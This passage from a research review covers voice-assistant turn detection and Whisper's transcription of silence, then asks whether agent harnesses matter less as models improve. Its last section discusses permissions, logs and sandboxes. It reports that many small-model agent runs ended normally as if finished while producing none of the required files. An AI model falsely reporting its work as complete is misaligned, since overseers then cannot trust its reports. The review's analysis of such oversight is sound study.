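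UAF also didn't fully take over speech and turn detection. When Li's team used its ordinary text output to report speech and turn states, the model began transcribing every 0.6-second chunk instead of waiting for a whole sentence, and it labelled too many turns as complete. The team had to add a small dedicated output for each task. The speech output still determines when transcription starts, much as a separate voice-activity detector would.

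*TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) describes a voice system that divides the work differently. A voice-activity detector (VAD) waits for 100 milliseconds of silence, and the system then uses the language model to judge whether the caller has finished. The model was trained on dialogues in which a marker ends every turn, so the system checks how likely that marker is to come next. The assistant answers if the marker's probability is above 0.3 or if the marker is among the 800 most likely continuations. The system has no separate turn classifier, but it keeps the VAD to prevent repeated attempts to answer while the caller is still talking.

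DuplexCascade and TASTE2 took the same public test of turn-taking, so their results can stand beside those of older systems:

| System | What triggers a turn | Talks during a natural pause | Answers a finished turn | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Full-duplex model | 98.0% | 94.1% | 0.27 s |
| Freeze-Omni | VAD and a separate end-of-turn output | 48.1% | 33.6% | 0.95 s |
| Gemini Live, earlier version | Google's own system | 31.0% | 65.5% | 1.30 s |
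| DuplexCascade | Language model, every 0.6 s | 22.2% | 83.2% | 1.72 s |
| TASTE2, better version | VAD, then language model | 38.9% | 90.8% | 1.21 s |

Freeze-Omni's poor result counts against older designs that leave the decision to an external detector. The two newest systems, TASTE2 and DuplexCascade, both leave it to the language model, and neither is clearly better than the other. TASTE2 answers half a second sooner and misses fewer turns, while DuplexCascade talks over fewer pauses. Moshi answered 94% of finished turns here but only 23% in TurnBench, where the sessions were much longer. It also talked during nearly every pause in this test, so its 94% doesn't show that it could recognise the end of a turn.

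TASTE2 relies on the VAD alone to detect interruptions. Any voice it detects stops the assistant before the recogniser has produced a word. TASTE2 therefore reacts very quickly, and it responded to every interruption in the test, but it presumably also stops for acknowledgements such as "mm-hm". UAF's training removed this weakness.

### Text invented during silence

DuplexCascade has no VAD, so it depends on the recogniser to output nothing when the caller is silent, and some recognisers don't. For example, if the caller puts the phone down to look for a diary, the recogniser may transcribe the noise of the room as "thank you for watching". The language model then receives a sentence that nobody said, and the receptionist replies to it.

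Whisper is known for transcribing words when nobody is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on audio that contained no speech. The model wrote words for 61.9% of the silent clips, 97.0% of the music and 89.9% of other sounds. Part of Whisper is a language model that continues text, so when the audio contains little information, it writes whatever is likely. Zolkepli cites an earlier study of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses and is more common among callers to hospitals than to most businesses. In that study, about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence.

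If better general models were solving this by themselves, larger versions of Whisper should invent less. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, found no such trend. With Whisper's own filter for silence switched on, it still produced text for these shares of clips without speech:

| Whisper version | Everyday sounds | City sounds | Mixed sound effects |
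|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 23.5% | 12.3% | 21.4% |
| Medium | 26.5% | 14.5% | 42.0% |
| Large-v3 | 44.3% | 76.1% | 21.4% |

The built-in filter is a weak check because the part of Whisper that writes the text also estimates whether anyone spoke. Newer versions have improved somewhat. In Zolkepli's test, the previous large version wrote words for 85.7% of silent clips. Whisper is an old design, though it is still downloaded far more than its rivals. NVIDIA added non-speech audio to the training of its newer Canary recogniser so that it would produce less text when no one is speaking.

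Training a recogniser on non-speech audio can teach it to stay quiet, but can also make it miss real speech. A Malaysian version of Whisper trained partly on such audio wrote words for only 16.7% of silent clips, but it recognised just 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the original. Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper both on noise that should produce no words and on recordings of a voice saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version wrote words for one of 42 silent clips (2.4%) and recognised 83% of the spoken phrases. However, it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

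Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed Whisper's internal activations instead. They compared the activations on noises that led to invented text with those on noises that didn't, and removed the difference whenever Whisper detected likely silence. Averaged over the three versions and three collections of sounds, the share of clips with invented text fell from 31.3% to 3.7%. But Whisper rejected between 0.4% and 10% of real speech, depending on the version and the recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports that a related method works nearly as well as retraining.

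A VAD in front of the recogniser addresses the same problem by not passing on audio without a voice. Zolkepli says that this helps, and the error rates above allow a rough estimate of how much. If Silero lets through 13% of non-speech sounds and Whisper writes words for 90% of those, the share of non-speech sounds that produce invented text falls from 90% to about 12%. The real figure could easily be higher, because both systems are likely to mistake a sound that resembles a voice for speech, and a long recording gives the VAD many chances to make a mistake. The VAD would also drop about 3% of real speech, so it has the same kind of drawback as the repairs inside Whisper.

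Even so, the evidence favours keeping a VAD in front of Whisper. Retraining leaves a lot of invented text on real recordings, and Zolkepli collected many of those recordings by looking for transcribed words where Silero detected no voice, so Silero should block them. A VAD also keeps working when engineers change the software that runs Whisper, whereas Whisper's usual settings for rejecting doubtful text can be lost. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, offers none of them.

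Filtering out a list of forbidden phrases takes less computation than running a voice-activity detector (VAD), and it can catch many of Whisper's hallucinations because the same phrases recur. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that two phrases made up about 35% of them. But the list also deletes a phrase when a caller really says it, whereas a VAD doesn't depend on the words.

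A hospital that moves to a recogniser trained on plenty of non-speech audio may gain very little from a separate voice-activity detector. It can check by running an hour of silent calls through the new recogniser with the detector switched off.

### Computing power and audio on the device

Even if a general model detected speech perfectly, it would have to run constantly. Silero can do this with little computation, but the most accurate detector that Tsoi and colleagues built takes 152 milliseconds to process 160 milliseconds of audio, so it barely keeps up with live audio. DuplexCascade calls a language model with 7 billion weights 100 times a minute, whether or not anyone is speaking.

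How much work a VAD saves depends on how much silence there is. If the hospital's callers speak for 40% of each call, a VAD can cut the large model's work by at most 60%. An assistant in a patient's room might listen all day and hear only one hour of speech. At one check every 0.6 seconds, its large model would run 144,000 times a day without a VAD and about 6,000 times with one. Falling prices weaken the cost argument for a VAD, as they do for safety classifiers, but without a VAD the room assistant's large model would still do 24 times as much work, which also matters on a battery-powered device.

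Small detectors can also run where large models can't. The end-of-turn detector that Helwani and colleagues built at Meta has 1.14 million weights and takes up less than 5 megabytes. An ordinary processor needs at most 2 milliseconds to run it on each 10 milliseconds of audio. It also tracks the main speaker, so that background voices don't trigger it. Compared with Smart Turn v3, it had a shorter median delay (36 milliseconds against about 900) and found more of the turn ends (87.7% against 58.9%). But it was less precise, and 43% of its signals were wrong, so an automated receptionist that acted on every signal would often interrupt callers. The detector would be more useful as a first stage that triggers a check by a better model, as the VAD does in TASTE2.

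If the voice-activity detector runs on the patient's own device, the device can hold back all audio until someone speaks. The hospital's servers then receive far less of what happens in the room, but they still receive the speech, which is usually the most private part, and any noise the detector mistakes for speech. To keep the speech in the room too, the hospital would have to run the recogniser there. This is already possible, because Whisper can run on a laptop. The detector would then mainly save power and keep Whisper from transcribing when no one is speaking.

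## Agents: does the harness matter less with a stronger model?

Cherny expects each new model to wipe out the gains that scaffolding gave the last one. Several 2026 studies make this testable because they ran a range of models in two or more harnesses. He looks roughly right on bug repair, where an elaborate harness adds less to stronger models. But when the task is writing a whole program, only the strongest models reliably benefit from such a harness. Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured the effect.

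### From a hundred lines to a full product

The minimal harness in most of these comparisons is mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of Python. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding harnesses and divided each into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety, coordination of several agents, and extensions. mini-SWE-agent has a bare version of nearly all of them. Its model has one tool, the bash command line. The harness never shortens the history of commands and outputs, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and number of steps. Its reported scores on bug repair are still in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times its size, although the scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates.

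OpenCode is a full product, with its own components for searching a code repository, using tools and managing context. Comparing it with mini-SWE-agent shows what the whole package is worth but not which parts are responsible. *Beyond the Model* therefore also built a harness called NanoHarness, which starts from mini-SWE-agent and adds simple versions of parts found in commercial products:

- File tools let the model read, write, edit and find files through structured requests instead of shell commands.
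- Context compression saves long outputs to disk and shortens old messages. If the history is still too long, a language model summarises it.
- A planning list holds up to ten items, and the harness reminds the model when the list goes out of date.
- Subagents start with an empty history, do one job and report back to the main agent. General subagents cover stages of software development, such as designing the architecture. Task-specific ones study the program to be copied, test the copy against it and review the result before submission.
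- Skills are written guides to jobs such as diagnosing a failed build. The model sees only a catalogue until it asks for one.

### Repairing bugs

SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from open-source projects, and an agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. *Beyond the Model* took results from the public leaderboard for models that developers had run both in mini-SWE-agent and in a fuller harness. One of the fuller harnesses, which the leaderboard lists only as "Tools", also has a result for a third model. The last column applies the formula for the share of errors removed:

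| Harness | Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain from the fuller harness | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.80% | 13.60 points | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.93% | 5.47 | 16% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.80% | 9.60 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.93% | 4.07 | 12% |
| Tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.80% | 10.40 | 22% |
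| Tools | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.93% | 7.47 | 21% |
| Tools | Claude 4 Opus | 67.60% | 5.60 | 17% |

OpenHands gained fewer points with the better model partly because there were fewer errors left to remove, but that explains less than half of the fall. If it had still removed 29% of the errors, it would have gained 10.1 points with Claude 4 Sonnet, not 5.47. The rest of the fall came from OpenHands removing a smaller share of the errors. Tools removed nearly the same share of errors from both Sonnet models, so almost all of the fall in its gain came from the better starting score.

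These are 2025 models, and the leaderboard wasn't a controlled experiment. *Beyond the Model* ran one on 300 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest.

The leaderboard fits that trend, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a lead of 2.67 points is only eight problems out of 300. If 45 problems came out differently in the two harnesses, chance alone could easily put one harness ahead by seven. Liu and Han found that swapping harnesses changed about as many outcomes as a simple rerun, which is a good reason for caution.

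With the DeepSeek models, OpenCode's benefit rose and then fell as the models got stronger. It hardly helped the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle ones more, and led by only two problems with the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (34.3% against 33.7%). *Beyond the Model* suggests that a very weak model can't use a complicated harness and a very strong one doesn't need it. If so, a developer who tests a harness on one model can't tell from that test whether it will help the next model more or less.

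Harnesses with equal scores can process different amounts of text. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode processed 37% less text per problem than mini-SWE-agent, so it might be worth using for that saving alone. With the strongest Qwen model, OpenCode solved those eight extra problems but processed about twice as much text as mini-SWE-agent.

### Building whole programs

ProgramBench tasks are much larger. The agent can run an existing program to see how it behaves, and must then write its own version from scratch, often tens of thousands of lines long. In GitTaskBench, agents must use existing repositories to complete practical tasks, working out the goal and the procedure themselves.

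On a sample of 70 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode helped the weaker models no more than mini-SWE-agent did. Only the two newest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, this advantage began with slightly earlier models, Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1. The full harness therefore helped weaker models more on bug repair, but helped stronger models more on these larger tasks.

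*Beyond the Model* then tested NanoHarness on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with the two newest models. The changes are relative to mini-SWE-agent, which scored 42.88 with Qwen and 45.14 with DeepSeek:

| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Planning list | Small gain | Small gain |
| Skills | Small gain | Larger gain |
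| General subagents | Loss | Loss |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All of NanoHarness | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| OpenCode instead | +8.80 | +7.34 |

The most useful parts did something specific to the task or gave the model a more convenient way to act. The general subagents, which divide work as a software company might, lowered the scores even though the agents did more work. With DeepSeek, they increased the amount of text processed by 52%. Sutton would have expected a ready-made division of labour to hinder the agents, but his essay doesn't explain why the task-specific subagents, which developers also designed by hand, helped most.

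Context compression cut the text processed by 54% for Qwen and 77% for DeepSeek, but it also removed details that the agents still needed. They took far fewer steps, 54 instead of 142 for DeepSeek, so they may have stopped before the work was done. A long programming task depends on exact requirements that the agent read hours earlier, and a summary easily loses them. The result covers one compression method with one set of limits, so it doesn't show that all compression is harmful. An agent whose history no longer fits in the model's context has to drop some of it.

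The best parts of a harness seem to work by making the agent investigate more sensibly. When copying jq, a tool for processing data files, the agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original 133 times and still passed only 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. With calcurse, a calendar program, the agent in mini-SWE-agent investigated too little. It looked at the original three times before writing its version and passed 62% of the tests, while in NanoHarness it looked 45 times and passed 75%. These two examples were selected, but they show why the number of tool calls is a poor measure of whether a harness is helping.

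A future model may learn to investigate this way without being told. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trend of training planning, tool use, checking and recovery into the model itself, as Harness-Zero did on a small scale. The gains on ProgramBench show that today's strongest models still benefit from these parts, but future models may not.

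### A failed prediction

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted in advance that stronger models would depend less on their harness, and published the prediction before collecting any data. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on its two easier levels, three times per question, in three harnesses:

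- ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop.
- Planner-actor-rater has one role make a plan, a second carry it out and a third decide whether the answer is good enough.
- Planner-then-executor makes a complete plan first and then follows it.

On the easier level, the prediction held for the three Claude models. Excluding runs ruined by a software defect, the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder level, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so the most capable Claude model had the largest gap. A statistical test over both levels also went against the prediction.

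The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs that ended because Anthropic's interface had begun to return an error code that its own published software couldn't read. This ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs in one of the planning harnesses and 53 in the other, but none in ReAct. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points, but it penalizes the planning harnesses for a defect unrelated to them. Excluding the runs may make the planning harnesses look better than they are, because the error occurred after the software had trimmed earlier web pages from the history. That happens in longer runs, which probably involve harder questions. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

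The bigger problem is that the harnesses had different tools. ReAct came with a web browser and no text editor, while the two planning harnesses had a text editor and a web search tool, which used the model vendor's own search where possible. Only the comparison between the two planning harnesses isolates the effect of structure. The table uses all runs on the harder level, with failed runs counted as wrong, and the last column follows from the published counts:

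| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap, all three | Gap, same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20.2 points | 20.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 9.7 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14.0 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 4.3 |

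With the same tools, Haiku, the weakest Claude model, is by far the most sensitive to its harness, as Starace had predicted. The contrast is stronger when failed runs are excluded, with gaps between harnesses of 27 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 2.5 for Opus. Haiku did worse with a fixed plan than with no plan, perhaps because a weak model writes a poor plan and then has to follow it. But Gemini, a strong model, was also sensitive to its harness, scoring 11 points higher when it planned first than with the other planning harness.

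The study's result fits the idea that Opus got more out of better tools, which would make those tools a complement. But the experiment changed the tools and the planning together, so it can't separate their effects or establish that stronger models depend more on how a harness organises their work. One researcher ran it on a single benchmark, whose answers are public.

Starace also switched off the models' written reasoning, and *Beyond the Model* did the same. A model that reasons at length before acting may plan without being made to, so these experiments could overstate what a harness's planning step adds to a model as people normally use it.

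GPT-6 Astra is a more recent example of a strong model that depended heavily on its harness. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without special training. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Managing the context helped here, whereas compressing it did harm on ProgramBench, so the quality and fit of a context-management component matter more than whether a harness has one. But comparing one model in two harnesses can't show whether the effect grows or shrinks as models improve.

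### Very small models

At the other end of the scale, a harness can decide whether the agent produces anything at all. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested five harnesses with models small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. Each of the 18 tasks asked for files, such as a cleaned data set or a report, and a program scored only what was on disk at the end. The scores run from 0 to 1:

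| Model size | Mingbird | pi | OpenCode | goose | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion weights | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.15 |

Wang and Huang built the winning harness, Mingbird, for models of this size. The other harnesses require more of the model. mini-SWE-agent ends the run if the model repeatedly fails to put its command in the required format, and three of the four models often got the format wrong. A harness that is almost sufficient for a frontier model is therefore close to useless for a very small one.

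The table supports two opposite answers. Mingbird's lead over the best of the other harnesses falls from 0.48 with the smallest model to 0.08 with the largest, which suggests that the choice of harness matters less with a larger model. But the spread between the best and worst harness rises from 0.65 to 0.82, which suggests that it matters more. Wang and Huang conclude that their data can't show which is right. The lead narrows because the best harnesses approach full marks, while the spread stays wide because one harness stays near the bottom at almost every model size. The 3.7-billion model also comes from a different family from the other three, and repeating the same set-up moved Mingbird's average by as much as 0.23.

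The individual mechanisms are more informative. With the smallest model, an agent in the pi harness asked for a directory listing 274 times, and 273 of the requests were identical. Each request failed and added an error message to the history until the context was full. Mingbird blocks repeated calls and, if necessary, clears part of the history. With one of its rules against repetition switched off, Mingbird's average score with the smallest model fell by 0.41, and on eight of the 18 tasks the agent produced none of the files it had produced with the rule on. The rule clearly had an effect, but the size of the loss is uncertain because a rerun can shift a single task's score by nearly as much.

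A rule like this substitutes for model quality. In pi, which has no such rule, about half of the runs with the smallest model left no files, but every run with the 4.7-billion-parameter model left some. Mingbird's checks on finished work, which stop the agent from declaring a task complete when files are missing or wrong, also seem to matter less with larger models. An earlier paper on the harness, *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026), put the value of these checks at 0.15 and argued that larger models supply this kind of control themselves. In the later tests, the checks added 0.08 and 0.12 with the two smallest models, though chance could explain both gains, and added nothing measurable with the two larger ones.

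### More reliable or more capable?

A harness can raise a model's score by making it succeed more often on tasks it could already do, or by bringing new tasks within reach. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, separate the two by running each task many times. Their measure is the expected share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts:

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)]

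Here n is the number of runs on a task, c is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose one agent always solves the same five of ten tasks, and another solves each of the ten half the time. Both score 50% with one attempt. With many attempts, the first stays at 50% and the second approaches 100%.

Kim's team had Claude Opus 5 repeatedly rewrite a smaller model's harness and keep the version that did best on a set of validation tasks. They then compared the smaller model in its improved harness with a larger model, or with the same model reasoning for longer, in the original harness. On LawBench, where a model predicts the charges from the facts of a criminal case, a model with 20 billion weights in the improved harness scored 16 points higher on a single attempt than one with 120 billion in the original. The larger model had overtaken the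 smaller one by the eleventh attempt, and led by 60% to 56% with 64 attempts.

The small model gained 25 points over its original harness on a single attempt, but only 3 points with 64 attempts. The new harness mostly made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes complete. A hospital that gets one attempt per phone call would still want those 25 points. But people also expect the next model to be more reliable, so it may provide the same gain without the new harness.

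The results were different when the harness could change what information the model received. Questions in HotpotQA require facts from more than one article. For one question, about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the right article in 128 runs. The improved harness searched for the name it had just found. It retrieved the article in 125 runs, and the model answered correctly in 122. Better reading would not have helped the model without the article, but a better model might have written the improved search itself.

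Larger models kept an advantage on the hardest questions. With a single attempt per question, a model with 8 billion weights and an improved harness beat one with 32 billion overall. With 128 attempts at each hard question, it solved 71–73% of them, while the larger model solved 78%. Kim and colleagues could not close that gap with any of the 40 harnesses from one round of optimisation, or with a new one tuned on hard questions. But the percentages imply only 41 hard questions, so the gap is two or three questions. On the hard tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, one improved harness scored the same as longer reasoning.

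The same paper contains a small example of Sutton's warning. Kim's team took the harness that had improved scores on LawBench and used it to sort customers' questions to a bank. The harness selected a prompt style based on the number and length of the labels. For the bank's labels, it selected a style that allows several answers, which suited LawBench because a court case can involve several charges. But each banking question has only one correct label, and with repeated attempts the model scored 11 points lower than it had with the original harness. Claude wrote this harness without a human designer, and it still contained an assumption that hurt performance when the task changed.

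### Why the results disagree

Bug repair usually follows a fixed routine of finding the fault, changing a few functions and running the tests. A capable model can follow that routine from the command line, so the harness has little left to organise. Copying a whole program has no such routine, and the agent has to keep track of many requirements. A stronger model can also do more with a tool that compares its copy with the original, because it can act on the results. Task type therefore explains why *Beyond the Model* found opposite trends with the same models and the same two harnesses.

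Ceiling effects explain some of the rest. Opus scored between 70% and 83% on GAIA's easier level in every harness, so the gaps there were bound to be smaller than on the harder level. In the small-model tests with the largest model, Mingbird and goose both got full marks on eight of the 18 tasks, so those tasks could no longer show a difference between them.

Flawed questions can keep the highest achievable score well below 100%. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole set. If no harness could have fixed them, OpenHands removed about 44% of the fixable errors with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 29% with Claude 4 Sonnet. This adjustment makes the decline somewhat gentler but doesn't eliminate it.

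OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorised a fix needs little help from a harness, so the harness could seem to lose value even if it still helped as much with unfamiliar bugs. *Beyond the Model* raises the related possibility that developers trained their models specifically on the kind of work in SWE-bench Pro. The finding won't carry over to a company's private code if a model has memorised answers, but it probably will if the model has learned a good routine for fixing bugs. In that case, the model really does part of the harness's job itself.

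The hospital's tasks are unlikely to be in any benchmark. Its booking procedure may depend on local rules and an old calendar system, so the harness could remain useful there for longer than the results on bug repair suggest. But booking an appointment is also short and routine, so the harness could stop being useful sooner. Each time the hospital changes models, it can find out by running the same calls several times through both its present harness and a minimal one, and counting completed bookings.

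### Permissions, logs and sandboxes

None of these studies measures the parts of a harness that restrict or record what an agent does. *Beyond the Model* lists permissions, logging and monitoring among the usual modules of a harness but leaves them out of its experiments. Its scores couldn't have shown the value of these modules anyway. With both harnesses, the agents worked on SWE-bench Pro and ProgramBench inside sealed containers with no network, so a destructive command could harm nothing outside the container.

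A benchmark can make a useful approval requirement look harmful. If the hospital's assistant has to wait for a nurse's approval before it cancels an operation, it will complete fewer tasks in a given time. It will then score lower on a test that counts only completed tasks, even if the nurse stops it from cancelling an operation by mistake.

Small and large harnesses differ most on this point in Barbaste and colleagues' comparison. Mini-SWE-agent has its two limits, while OpenAI's Codex has written policy rules, a language model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox for each of three operating systems. A stronger model may need fewer corrections from the reviewer, which does much the same job as the classifiers for agent actions discussed earlier. But it will need the sandbox at least as much if its owner also gives it access to more valuable systems.

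The developers of these products seem to see a similar division. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight of the harnesses in April and July 2026 and found that developers had moved rules about the agent's behaviour out of the written prompt and into configuration settings. A setting that forbids a command works the same way whichever model is running, whereas advice in a prompt depends on the model to follow it. Claude Code's developers deleted most of the advice in their prompt when better models no longer needed it.

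Logs and outside checks also matter when the agent's report is wrong. In the small-model tests, 127 of 357 runs produced none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally, as though the agent had finished. A system that relied on the exit status would have counted those 85 as successes. Larger models leave far fewer empty folders, but staff are less likely to notice a rare false report once they have stopped expecting one.
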